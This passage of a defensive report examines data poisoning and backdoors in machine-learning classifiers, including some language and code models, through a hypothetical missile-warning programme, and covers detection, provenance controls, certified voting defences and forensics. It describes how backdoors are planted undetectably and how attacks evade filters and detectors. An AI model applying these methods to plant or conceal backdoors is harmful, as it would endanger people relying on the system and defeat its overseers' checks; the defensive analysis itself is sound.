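Public research has demonstrated only parts of this attack. *CIS-BA* (2025) used an arrangement of ordinary objects in a scene, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead, to trigger a backdoor in an object detector. The attack's success levelled off once about 0.9% of the training images contained the arrangement, and normal detection stayed stable. *Mirage* (2026), which concerns LiDAR (a sensor that maps surroundings with laser pulses), describes earlier work in which a physical object triggered a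 backdoor that carried over to real deployments. Those attackers also relabelled the affected objects, which an outsider staging events could not do. *Mirage* itself presents an attack that changes scenes but not labels.

None of this shows that a state could fool a missile-warning satellite by staging events. The Space Force's software weighs a track's speed and altitude, which a fire on the ground lacks. The attack seems most plausible for short burns partly hidden by cloud, where the sensor records little besides a flash. Staging events would also be slow and expensive, and the adversary would have to guess which ones end up in the training set.

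An error in the simulator can do similar damage without an enemy. Suppose the settings file gives the new missile's plume half its true brightness. Rerunning the simulator would only reproduce the error, so the two people who approve the file have to notice it. If the missile is new and foreign, they may have no better estimate than the contractor. The most useful test is to compare the simulated launches with the 40 real ones, which checks whether the data is accurate rather than where it came from. Once someone finds the error, the lineage records show which simulated launches used the setting, and the contractor can regenerate them.

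### Models that arrive poisoned, and changes to code and parameters

Many developers start with a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and adapt it. If the missile-warning programme did this with an image model, the controls on its own 200,000 records would not detect a backdoor already in that model.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors of this kind by changing the parameters of already trained image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the backdoors worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images with the trigger, depending on the model. Three published detectors were little better than chance at telling backdoored models from clean ones. Further training on clean data weakened some backdoors but not others, so a programme could not rely on its own fine-tuning to remove one.

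The changes also lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. A buyer who knew the original model's accuracy might notice the larger drops, but most buyers would have only the altered copy to test.

Choudhary and colleagues also proved, on the assumption that a certain statistical problem is hard, that no efficient test of the parameters can detect the backdoor. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean version to which they added random noise. Anyone who has the original developer's signed hash can still see at once that the file has changed, so a provenance check can expose an alteration that such tests would miss, provided the original model was sound. If the developer planted the backdoor before signing, the hash matches, and the buyer has only the developer's assurances about its data and, later, a bill of materials that lists every model built on the backdoored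 one.

The same distinction between changes made before and after approval or signing applies to the programme's own training code and finished model. If an engineer changes the code after approval, the attestation for the training run contains a hash that is not on the approved list. If malicious lines were already there when two colleagues reviewed the code, that review was the only chance to find them. If someone edits the model between signing and deployment, it fails its signature check. If the trainer edits the parameters before signing them, the model passes, and the edit can be detected only if someone else repeats the training run or if the original run used attested hardware.

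### Backdoors that leave the data untouched

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who sends data to an outside company and receives a trained classifier. It proves that the company could plant a backdoor that the customer could not detect and, using a secret key, change the classifier's answer on any input by adjusting the input slightly.

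They gave two versions of the result:

- The black-box version applies to any classifier but assumes that the customer can only submit inputs and read the answers. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.
- The white-box version assumes that the customer can examine every parameter and all the training data. It covers only two simple kinds of model, one built on random features and one a network with a single hidden layer.

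In the white-box version, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. If the missile-warning contractor did this, the dataset's root would be correct, every label would have its two signatures, and the bill of materials would be accurate.

The theorem assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe and that the customer has ordinary computing power. It also assumes that the attacker carries out the training, so an annotator or data supplier could not use the method. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker also has to make precise changes to the input. For a rocket, that means controlling the exact values a satellite records despite cloud and sensor noise,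 which seems very difficult. It would be easier for an insider at the ground station, who could edit the values directly.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) relaxes some of these limits by extending the white-box result to networks with many layers. The result holds if the first layer consists of fixed random numbers that compress the input and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Anyone with the key can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as nearly the same. With enough compression, even unlimited computing power would barely help someone tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The training data is again identical, and only the first layer's random numbers differ.

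Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the 2022 paper, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. In one of the paper's constructions, someone without the backdoor key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as those the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, though it may be undetectable.

The defence is to take the choice of random numbers away from the trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply them, or that several servers generate them jointly, in which case one honest server is enough. A rule designed by Choi and colleagues serves the same purpose by making the trainer derive the random seed from the hashes of all the records. The lineage record has to store a short seed and name a standard generator, so that an auditor can recompute the starting values. The trainer would then have practically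 no chance of finding a seed that gives the planted values. If the record stores the starting values themselves, an auditor who repeats the run will reproduce the backdoor.

A programme might also remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is sometimes possible, depending on the mathematical structure of the correct answers. No one knows whether the boundary between launches and other events has a structure that allows this. The 2022 paper proposed adding random noise to inputs, but the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's adjustments are.

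In theory, a defender can recover the secret rule behind a backdoor planted only through labels, given full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Kaneko (2026) observes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a training procedure which installs a trigger from labelled examples has learned to recognise that trigger, so the defender can run the same procedure to recover the rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In tests on four language models, the attacker installed a simple rule with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93%. For a rule designed to be hard to learn, both were at about 50%, no better than guessing.

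Kaneko assumes that the defender has representative examples with and without the trigger, and can tell from the output when the backdoor has fired. Neither is easy in missile warning, where the wrong answer "not a launch" is also the right answer for most events. The ledger could help investigators find the examples if they identify an insider, because it contains every record he relabelled, including the ones he used. Kaneko's result does not cover attackers who tailor the sensor data to the trigger, or trainers who choose the random numbers.

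### Gradual change, sudden change and no change

The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC offers a rule of thumb for interpreting changes in a deployed model's performance. A slow decline is more likely to be caused by drift, meaning that the world has gradually come to differ from the training data, while an abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be caused by an attacker.

The rule fits crude attacks that degrade the whole model, but it fits backdoors badly because they may not change ordinary performance at all. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping, a crude attack, with backdoors on standard images of handwritten digits and clothing. Label flipping visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors worked on 96.67% to 100% of images with the trigger, while accuracy on normal images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points for digits and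 fell by at most 3.3 points for clothing. The largest fall came when the researchers poisoned a fifth of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would need.

Operators who watched a backdoored missile-warning model for years would see no decline, gradual or abrupt, until the enemy used the trigger, which would be too late for the rule to help.

The rule can also mislead when there is no attacker. The guidance's examples of drift include an upstream system changing from miles to kilometres and the appearance of a kind of malware that is new to the model. Either could cause an abrupt drop, as could an ally's new satellite or the outbreak of a war. Conversely, an adversary who staged a few events a month could produce a decline that looks like drift.

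In missile warning, launches are so rare that operators may not be able to tell a sudden drop in a model's recall from a gradual one. If there are five real launches a month and recall drops overnight from 99% to 90%, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, in the following month and about 79% over three months. By the time operators had seen enough misses to be sure that recall had fallen, they could not tell whether the drop had taken a day or six months. An abrupt change is a good reason to investigate, but operators should not treat a steady or slowly falling score as evidence that nobody has tampered with the model.

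### The case for controls that miss some attacks

Defenders of provenance controls can accept all of this and still argue that the controls are worth having, mainly because they shrink the set of possible attackers. Without them, any database administrator, data engineer or intruder with stolen credentials could flip the labels on the 40 launches at any time before training. The controls force an attacker to corrupt a source before the first signature, deceive the sensors, win over a second analyst or control the training itself, each of which takes more skill, money or luck than editing a table.

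They also expect the controls to deter insiders. An analyst knows that the ledger permanently holds his signature beside each label, and that he risks prison if anyone ever finds a false one. This argument is reasonable for staff whom the service can identify and arrest. It is weaker for an employee of a foreign supplier, and it does not apply to a state that lights fires on its own territory. Deterrence also depends on someone eventually noticing the attack, so an analyst who expects a targeted attack to stay hidden until a war may not worry much about the ledger.

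The strongest argument for provenance and lineage controls is that they help trace poisoned data to its source and repair the damage. According to guidance from ASD's ACSC, provenance tracking should help organisations identify where maliciously modified data came from. If the commercial supplier turns out to have delivered poisoned records, the service can remove the supplier's 10,000 records, keep the other 190,000 and retrain. Without lineage, it might have to distrust the whole dataset, including 2,000 real launches that would take about thirty years to replace. A signature identifies only the key used to sign the data, so investigators would still have to work out whether the supplier was dishonest or had itself been deceived.

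A series of passed checks can make people less careful. How serious this danger is depends on how the programme uses the controls. Once hashing and two-person review have blocked the easier routes, the remaining attackers will try to attack before the data is first signed or through the training run. The programme's analysts should therefore spend their inspection time on supplier deliveries, simulator settings, pre-trained models and the few real launches of each new missile.

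## Using provenance to search for poisoned data

Analysts cannot closely inspect every supplier delivery and simulator setting, so they need software to help them choose which records to examine first. Most statistical methods for detecting poisoned data use only the records themselves. These methods work better with provenance, because an attacker usually controls only some of the sources, and software can test all the records from one source as a group.

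### Leaving out one source at a time

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic method. The developer picks a provenance feature, such as the device that recorded the data, and groups the records by it. For each group, software trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without that group, then compares the two on a set of trusted records. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, the software removes the group as suspect. With four sources, the missile-warning programme would need only five training runs if it flagged none of them.

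The researchers tested the method against two published attacks on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. In the first test, two of twelve simulated devices sent 200 poisoned points to a training set of about 1,000, which lowered accuracy by about 20%. The defence began to help once the trusted set had 120 points, and with 280 the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on clean data. The second test used images of the handwritten digits 0 and 4, with 20 poisoned images among 120. Results improved greatly with 90 trusted images and were nearly perfect with 150. But a developer with 150 trusted images and 120 untrusted ones could train on the trusted ones alone, so it is unclear how well the method works when trusted data is scarce.

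The method depends on poisoned data being concentrated in particular sources. In the tests, compromised devices sent only poisoned data and honest devices sent none, but a real insider might alter 40 of the 31,500 records in the service's archive. Baracaldo and colleagues also assumed that sources do not collude and that nobody can forge the provenance data. Signed lineage records would make such forgery difficult. Both attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, and a drop in overall accuracy is easier to measure than a failure to recognize one missile type.

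The defence can also make the model less accurate. When only 10% of the devices were compromised and each device sent 50 points, accuracy was 83.4% with the defence and 85.8% without it, presumably because the software had discarded honest data. The software flags a group if leaving it out improves the score at all. If leaving out harmless groups changes the score only by chance, about half of them will be flagged. The programme should therefore repeat each run with several random seeds and act only on improvements larger than the variation between seeds.

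Leaving out small groups of data works better than leaving out large ones. The service's archive holds 1,500 of the 2,000 real launches, so a model trained without it would almost certainly do worse, even if someone had poisoned part of the archive. Lineage records let the programme form smaller groups by satellite, delivery, annotator or version of the labelling instructions. If one insider flipped the labels on the 40 launches of the new missile, leaving out everything he labelled might let the model recognise the missile from simulated launches alone. Overall accuracy would hardly change, but recall on that missile type would rise.

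Baracaldo and colleagues designed a second version for developers with no trusted data. It splits each source's records at random between a training set and an evaluation set. When the software leaves a source out of training, it also leaves that source out of the evaluation, so that the source's poisoned records cannot distort the measured accuracy. In a small simulation, removing the poison from training moved the model's decision boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. Measured accuracy nevertheless fell from 82% to 78% when the source's other poisoned points stayed in the evaluation set, so the software would have kept the poison. When those points were also removed, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. The researchers had not yet tested this version as thoroughly as the first.

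A theoretical result also favours keeping the sources separate. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves that learning remains possible when an adversary manipulates fewer than half of the sources (at most one of four, for example), if each source supplies enough data. It also proves that merging the sources and applying a robust training procedure to the pooled data does not guarantee a robust model.

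### Rejecting records one by one

An older method, RONI, tests records one at a time and, according to Vassilev and colleagues, excludes any that lower the model's accuracy when added. They expand the name as "Region of Non-Interest", while Baracaldo and colleagues use "Reject on Negative Impact", which describes the method better.

RONI works poorly when many poisoned records have the same effect. If the software leaves out one of the 40 flipped labels, the model still learns the wrong answer from the other 39. On a test set of 5,000 records, the smallest possible change in accuracy is 0.02 percentage points, and removing one training record out of 200,000 will rarely change accuracy even that much. Testing all 200,000 records would also take about 139 days at one minute per training run.

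In the tests by Baracaldo and colleagues, an improved version of RONI performed poorly against the first attack at every size of trusted set. It needed 120 trusted images before it helped against the second attack. However, it did better than the grouped method when only 10% of the devices were compromised and each sent 50 or 70 points.

### Outliers and activations

Other methods screen for records that differ from the rest, such as those far from their class average or nearest neighbours. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters. They stopped existing attacks but not new ones designed to evade them. By poisoning 3% of the data, the new attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

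Koh and colleagues evaded some filters by placing poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours. For the other filters, they computed positions just within the filter's limits. They assumed the attacker knew a great deal, including the test data and the training procedure, and attacked only simple linear classifiers. In the missile-warning example, 3% would be 6,000 records. The commercial supplier or the simulator contractor could deliver that many, but a single annotator could hardly relabel that many unnoticed.

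Activation clustering instead examines a trained neural network's activations, the intermediate values the network computes when it processes a record. The software divides the activations for all records with the same label into two clusters and flags the smaller one, on the assumption that records with a backdoor trigger end up together. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirms that poisoned records separated from clean ones under many known attacks. It also presents attacks that made the separation much less clear by using more varied triggers and weakening the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen class.

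Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared screening methods on four clean-label backdoors, each poisoning 1% of a set of 50,000 photographs. Activation clustering cut one backdoor's success rate from 91% to 4% but had practically no effect on the other three, which still worked 89% to 94% of the time. FLARE, another method, cut the success rates of those three to about 10% or less, but it discarded so much clean data that the model's accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

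Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, compares each record with 20 examples that an expert has verified as clean and two verified as poisoned. It reduced the four backdoors' success rates to between 13% and 46%. Against three attacks without triggers, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned photographs. A military programme would probably have two confirmed poisoned records only after an incident, though lineage could then help investigators find more from the same source. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make new poisoned records less similar to those already found.

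*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defence must assume something about the data or the attack. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Filters for language-model data face the same difficulty. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that survived 11 such filters.

Provenance adds evidence that an attacker may be unable to disguise. The commercial supplier provides 10,000 of the 48,000 real events that are not launches, or 21%. If a filter flagged 600 of these events at random, about 125 would come from the supplier. If 500 of the flagged events do, analysts should examine the supplier's records first, even if each record looks normal on its own. The records may still be harmless, since a different sensor could also make them stand out.

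### Voting among separately trained models

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) argues that a defence with a guarantee may be preferable to one that seems to work better but offers none. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced in a paper of that name, gives a different kind of guarantee. It limits how much poisoned records can change the models' combined prediction, but does not find those records. The developer divides the training set into separate partitions, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new event.

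Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 that an event is a launch. Each record is in only one model's training partition, so altering it can switch at most one vote from "launch" to "not a launch". Altering 14 records can therefore narrow the vote to 26 to 24 at worst, which leaves the result unchanged. Altering 15 could produce a tie.

At 25 to 25, the tie rule decides. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give ties to the class with the smaller number. If n₁ is the winner's votes and n₂ the runner-up's, the number of changed votes that the result is certain to survive is

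⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. For a vote of 40 to 10, this gives 14 or 15. The programme should number the classes so that ties go to "launch", since an operator can dismiss a false alarm but may never see a launch that the software has filtered out. An attacker would then need at least 16 altered records to hide this launch.

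The guarantee depends on how the developer assigns records to partitions. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. Altering an image can then move it to another partition, affecting both the model that loses the original and the one that gains the altered version. A guarantee against fourteen changes would then cover only seven altered records. The programme can avoid this by assigning each record by an unchangeable identifier that the ledger issues on arrival.

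*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to linked data, where the partition rule also determines how many models one altered item can affect. The missile-warning programme would have to keep all ten augmented copies of a launch in the same partition. It should also avoid computing brightness corrections from the whole dataset, because a single record could then influence all 50 models. Levine and Feizi found and corrected a small error of this kind in software they had borrowed.

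*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the vote also protects against backdoors if the attacker cannot succeed without poisoning the training data. Real attacks may do less damage than the guarantee allows. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports tests in which an attacker manipulated 10% of a small language model's data on preferred answers. The attack succeeded in 9% to 47% of cases against a single model, but in at most 3% against a vote of 20 models.

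### Four sources, four voters

The programme could instead train one model on each of its four sources. The guarantee would then hold up to a given number of corrupt sources rather than altered records. A supplier that poisoned all 10,000 of its records could still change only one vote, whereas with 50 mixed partitions, 16 of those records might be enough to hide the launch.

Four voters leave little margin, however. If ties go to "launch", overturning a "launch" result would take three corrupt sources when the vote is unanimous and two when it is 3 to 1. Overturning a "not a launch" result would take two when the vote is unanimous and only one when it is 3 to 1, because a single changed vote would create a tie.

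In practice the margin is even smaller, because the supplier's records contain no launches and a model trained only on them would always vote "not a launch". The best possible vote for a real launch is therefore 3 to 1, and only if the model trained on the ally's 500 launches and the one trained only on simulations both recognise it. If either fails, the vote is 2 to 2, and one corrupt source can hide the launch.

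### What it costs to divide 2,000 launches

With 50 mixed partitions, each model would learn from 4,000 records, of which only 40 are real launches. If the programme assigned the 40 records of the new missile at random, about 22 of the 50 models would receive none. The vote on that missile could then be close even without an attack, and a few altered records could change the result of a close vote.

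Fifty models would not guarantee a correct answer either if an insider flipped all 40 labels. Even if ties go to "launch", a guarantee would require at least 80 models, all voting "launch" when trained on clean data. With 80, each model would have 25 real launches to learn from, and at least half would have to recognise the new missile without having seen a real example of it.

Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on photographs and traffic signs. They also tested a version in which every model learns from all the sensor data but only from the labels in its own partition. This version protects only against flipped labels, because it assumes the unlabelled data is clean.

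| Data and type of attack | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated for at least half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, added or removed records | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs, added or removed records | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs, added or removed records | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, added or removed records | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photographs, flipped labels | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
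| Photographs, flipped labels | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |

For comparison, Han and colleagues trained undivided models of a newer design on the same photographs and reached about 95% accuracy. Adding partitions can even reduce the tolerance, as the first four rows show, because weaker models agree less often. The label-only version loses much less accuracy. It would suit the service's own archive, where hashes and signatures protect the sensor files and an insider is more likely to target the labels, but not the supplier's records, which may arrive with poisoned sensor data.

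*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later proposed using each record in several models in a planned way, which improves the guarantee without requiring more data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that both kinds of voting are already close to the best possible when the models need as few examples as possible, but this depends on an unproven conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the programme would gain more from a model that learns well from 40 launches than from a better way of counting votes.

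Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, question whether many partitions are necessary. The usual guarantee assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote, but they calculated how many flips each model could withstand. On photographs, an ensemble of 10 models withstood 219 flips in the median case, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than an ensemble. The calculation covers only flipped labels and is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, so it would be approximate for a real classifier. Still, a programme with data from few launches has reason to try ten partitions before fifty.

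### A separately guarded test set

Leave-one-out comparisons need test records that the attacker has not touched. Han and colleagues cite a study in which five defences that rely on a trusted set all failed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. In the same study, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct.

The programme should therefore choose test records by their history rather than their appearance. It might accept only records of launches that a separate radar confirmed and that two analysts outside the training team labelled independently. A different custodian should sign the test set and store it on a separate system. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes signing test data along with training data, so that a second attack on the test set would leave evidence. Developers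 should receive scores rather than the records, since an attacker who knows the test set can design poison to evade it.

Testing also takes scarce launch records away from training. The programme has 44 real records of the new missile, 40 for training and 4 for testing. Suppose a clean model misses 25% of the missile's launches, a poisoned one misses 75%, and the programme investigates any model that misses at least half of the test records. With 4 test records, a clean model would trigger a false alarm 26% of the time. With 10, the false alarm rate would fall to 8% and the chance of catching a poisoned model would rise from 95% to 98%, but only 34 records would remain for training.

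### Poison in every source, and faults in the test set

Leaving out one source does not help if the others contain the same poison. Suppose an adversary stages fires that resemble its new missile, and satellites belonging to the service, the ally and the supplier all record them. Whichever source the programme leaves out, the model can still learn from the other two to dismiss the missile. An ingestion script that altered every source would have the same effect.

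Spreading altered records across partitions also helps an attacker change the result of the vote. A thousand altered records in one partition change at most one vote, but 16 in different partitions may hide a launch that would otherwise be detected by 40 votes to 10. Keeping the partition rule secret helps the defender only slightly, because an attacker altering records at random would need only about 20 on average to reach 16 different partitions.

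Even if all the records that create a backdoor come from one supplier, leaving them out of training does not change the test score, because the test set lacks the trigger. A larger test set would help only if it happened to include the trigger.

Errors shared by the training and test data can reverse the result of the comparison. Suppose both teams of analysts followed instructions to label very short burns as sun glint, while the ally labelled such launches correctly. A model trained without the ally's records would then agree more often with the false test labels and appear more accurate. The software would recommend removing the ally's data, which contains the only correct labels for those launches.

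## Testing the controls and responding to a failed check

The controls protect the missile-warning programme only if they are working. An engineer may have switched off the hash check to meet a deadline, or reviewers may approve every request. An assessor from outside the programme should therefore test the controls directly instead of relying on written procedures.

### The evidence to ask for

The assessor first needs the share of records with an unbroken lineage. Software can calculate it by following the signed attestations from each training record back to a sensor file, a simulator run or a supplier's delivery. The assessor should break the result down by source and label. If the lineage were complete for everything except the 2,000 real launches, the overall share would be 99%, even though the missing 1% has the most influence on the model. The assessor should also count records traceable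 to a sensor separately from those whose history begins on the day the programme first signed its archive.

Next, the assessor should watch the training software refuse bad datasets. A successful run on a good dataset is weak evidence, since software that accepted everything would pass too. The assessor could submit five faulty copies:

- one with a single changed label
- one with a deleted record
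- last year's version, with its valid signature
- one signed with a revoked key
- one containing a label change that only one analyst signed

The training software should refuse all five. The assessor should also find out who can override a refusal, and should read the log of every override.

Key and access records show whether the signatures can be trusted. The assessor compares the accepted public keys with the staff list, looking for people who have left or who hold two accounts. Signatures dated when the signer was on leave need an explanation, as does one administrator controlling both the label database and the ledger.

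### Altering records on purpose

In a seeded test, authorised testers alter a known set of records and measure how many the controls catch. They can test software on an isolated copy of the pipeline, but testing reviewers realistically requires putting false requests into the ordinary queue. Someone outside the programme should keep a sealed list of the alterations. Because leftover alterations could poison the model, nobody should release a dataset until a comparison with the earlier manifest shows that every altered record is gone.

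| Seeded alteration | Control tested | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Label or infrared frame edited after signing | Hash check | All caught |
| False label change requested by one analyst | Second reviewer | Some caught |
| False labels in a mock supplier delivery | Inspection on arrival | Some caught |
| Wrong plume brightness in the simulator settings | The two people who approve the file | Uncertain |
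| Correctly labelled records with a faint trigger | Statistical screening | Many missed |

A single miss in the first row means the software is faulty or someone has bypassed it. Repeating the same edit a hundred times adds little, so testers should vary the file type and the route they use to make the change. They should also record how long detection takes. If the software checks hashes only before training and the programme trains twice a year, a change could go unnoticed for six months. A nightly check would shorten that to a day.

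Testing human review requires larger samples. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 false requests, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Even if they catch all 20, they might be missing up to 14% of such requests. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to catch 299 false requests in a row, which is about as many as the real label changes the programme handles in a year. A programme this small can detect poor reviewing, but it cannot confirm a miss rate that low.

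There is no agreed pass mark either. Courtney notes that each US service's test authority sets its own standards for sample sizes and adversarial scenarios. The assessor and the programme should therefore agree on the required catch rates before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

### Rechecking a sample compared with checking hashes

An assessor might instead have analysts recheck a random sample of labels. Suppose an intruder changed 50 of the 200,000 labels. Each changed label has a chance of 1 − n/200,000 of escaping a sample of n records, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is about

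1 − (1 − n/200,000)⁵⁰.

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 11,600 records. At 15 minutes each, that is 2,900 hours, or well over a year of one person's work.

The analyst also has to recognise the false label. If she recognises half of those she sees, the sample has to double to about 23,300 records. If she recognises only 10%, it has to grow to about 116,300, more than half the dataset. A sample of 11,600 would contain about three of the 50 changed labels on average. If 1% of all labels were honest mistakes, it would also contain about 116 mistakes, and the three changed labels would probably not look like an attack.

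Sampling only the records labelled "launch" would be quicker, but it would miss any launches that the intruder had relabelled "not a launch".

By contrast, a manifest made before the change identifies all 50 in minutes. The assessor should use sampling for errors that a manifest cannot reveal, such as labels that were already wrong when someone signed them.

### What the Pentagon's test manual requires

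*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets US Department of Defense rules for testing AI systems, supports much of this work. It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which assesses its survivability and lethality. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, the training from labelled examples that the missile-warning classifier uses. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

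Testers must have an independent test dataset that shares no record with the training, validation or ordinary test sets. They must not show it to the developers, although they share the ordinary test set with them. A trusted agent, appointed with the test organisations, helps build and maintain the test data. The agent can check for overlap by comparing event times and locations, which would also reveal an augmented copy or the ally's recording of the same launch, both of which a hash comparison would miss.

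The department does not say that a separate team must label the independent set, so that set could contain the same labelling mistakes as the training data. The assessor should ask for the independent set's labelling history and check that the set meets the stricter conditions for a guarded test set.

The test strategy must also include data cards, which describe how a dataset's owners collected, processed, used and secured it. A card is only a description, but the assessor can check it against the manifest and ledger. If the card lists 10,000 supplier records and the manifest contains 10,400, someone has to explain the difference.

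The Department of Defense manual does not mention hashes, digital signatures or two-person review. However, programme managers must give testers access to the training data and its metadata, which should be enough to obtain most of the evidence described above. Live-fire tests must also include data poisoning, which is the closest the manual comes to requiring a seeded test.

Courtney argues that the department still treats security testing and operational testing separately, so a system could pass its operational tests and remain vulnerable to a deliberate attack. He wants adversarial testing to be mandatory in testing every AI model. The live-fire rule partly meets this demand, but testers could satisfy it by poisoning a copy of the model's data without testing whether the programme's own controls would have stopped the attack.

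### When a check fails

If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the joint guidance published by ASD's ACSC tells developers to abort the run and audit the whole database for modifications. It does not set out the rest of the response. A fuller procedure would have seven steps:

1. Abort the training run, and do not let anyone override the check to meet a deadline.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the dataset as found, along with its manifest, the ledger, and the access and key records, then hash the copies and give them to a custodian outside the programme.
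3. Audit the database. Compare every record with the signed manifest, and look up each difference in the ledger and access logs.
4. Find the last trusted version of the dataset.
5. Use the bills of materials to list every model and derived dataset that may be affected.
6. Decide whether to withdraw any model already in use.
7. Retrain from trusted data and test the new model before releasing it.

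The programme should preserve copies of the evidence before repairing anything, because engineers tend to restore files from a backup, which may overwrite the only trace of what an intruder did. Many failures will have harmless causes, such as an expired certificate or a converted file, but making the copies takes little effort. The programme should also limit who hears of the failure at first, since an insider who learned of it could delete evidence elsewhere.

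The last trusted version may be older than the last version that passes its checks. Suppose version 3.3 fails on 10 June, and the audit finds 50 labels that someone changed on 2 June through an administrator's account. The access log shows that an intruder first used that account on 20 April. The custodian signed version 3.3 on 1 May, so restoring it as signed would remove the 50 changes but keep anything the intruder altered in the eleven days before signing. Version 3.2, signed in January, is the last one the programme can trust, at least with respect to this intruder. Engineers can restore it, then check later records and add them back one group at a time.

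### Tracing a missed launch back to training records

Sometimes no check fails and the first sign of poisoning is a wrong answer, such as a launch that the model dismissed and a radar later confirmed. Investigators then have to trace the mistake back to the records that caused it.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for this. It needs the misclassified input, the model and the complete training set. Software first estimates how each record affects the model's parameters and divides the records into two clusters with similar effects. It then adjusts the model to behave roughly as if it had never learned from one of the clusters, and measures the loss on the wrong answer. A low loss means the model is confident in that answer. If ℓ is the loss before the adjustment and ℓ⁻ the loss after it, the cluster counts as innocent when

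ℓ⁻ ≤ ℓ.

If unlearning a cluster of records does not reduce the model's confidence in its mistake, the software treats the cluster as innocent and sets it aside. It then divides the remaining records again, and stops when it can remove no more. In one backdoor test, the loss started at 0.09, fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned an innocent cluster, and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned the poisoned one.

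The researchers tested the method against six attacks on image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. Influence functions, an older technique that estimates each record's effect separately, scored below 69% on both measures in a simple backdoor test. Disguising the poisoned records lowered the method's accuracy by only a few percentage points, and most disguises also made the attack less successful.

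The malware test is probably the most relevant to missile warning because its classifier uses a table of 2,351 numerical features, much as the Space Force's software uses speeds and altitudes. However, none of the six attacks flipped labels on one type of object without using a trigger. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data in the three image backdoors with false labels, compared with 0.02% for the 40 flipped launches, so we can't assume that the method would find such a small group.

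The method can also help show whether a mistake came from poisoning. Shan and colleagues tested it on ordinary errors and on inputs designed to fool an unpoisoned model, and it never wrongly attributed one to poisoning. But they warn that an attacker could craft a misclassification that the software would wrongly trace to an innocent supplier. They want a person to confirm any accusation and say that assigning blame requires reliable provenance data. The missile-warning programme's ledger could supply that data, for instance by showing that one annotator labelled 38 of 40 flagged records.

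Later methods address other kinds of system. For example, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, trace unsafe suggestions from code-writing models back to the training data. A language model describes the unsafe code, a search finds similar code in the training data, and the language model judges each match. Most of the attacks they tested hid 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones, a share close to that of the 40 launches. But the method relies on the bad output resembling the poisoned examples, and the output "not a launch" gives the search nothing to match.

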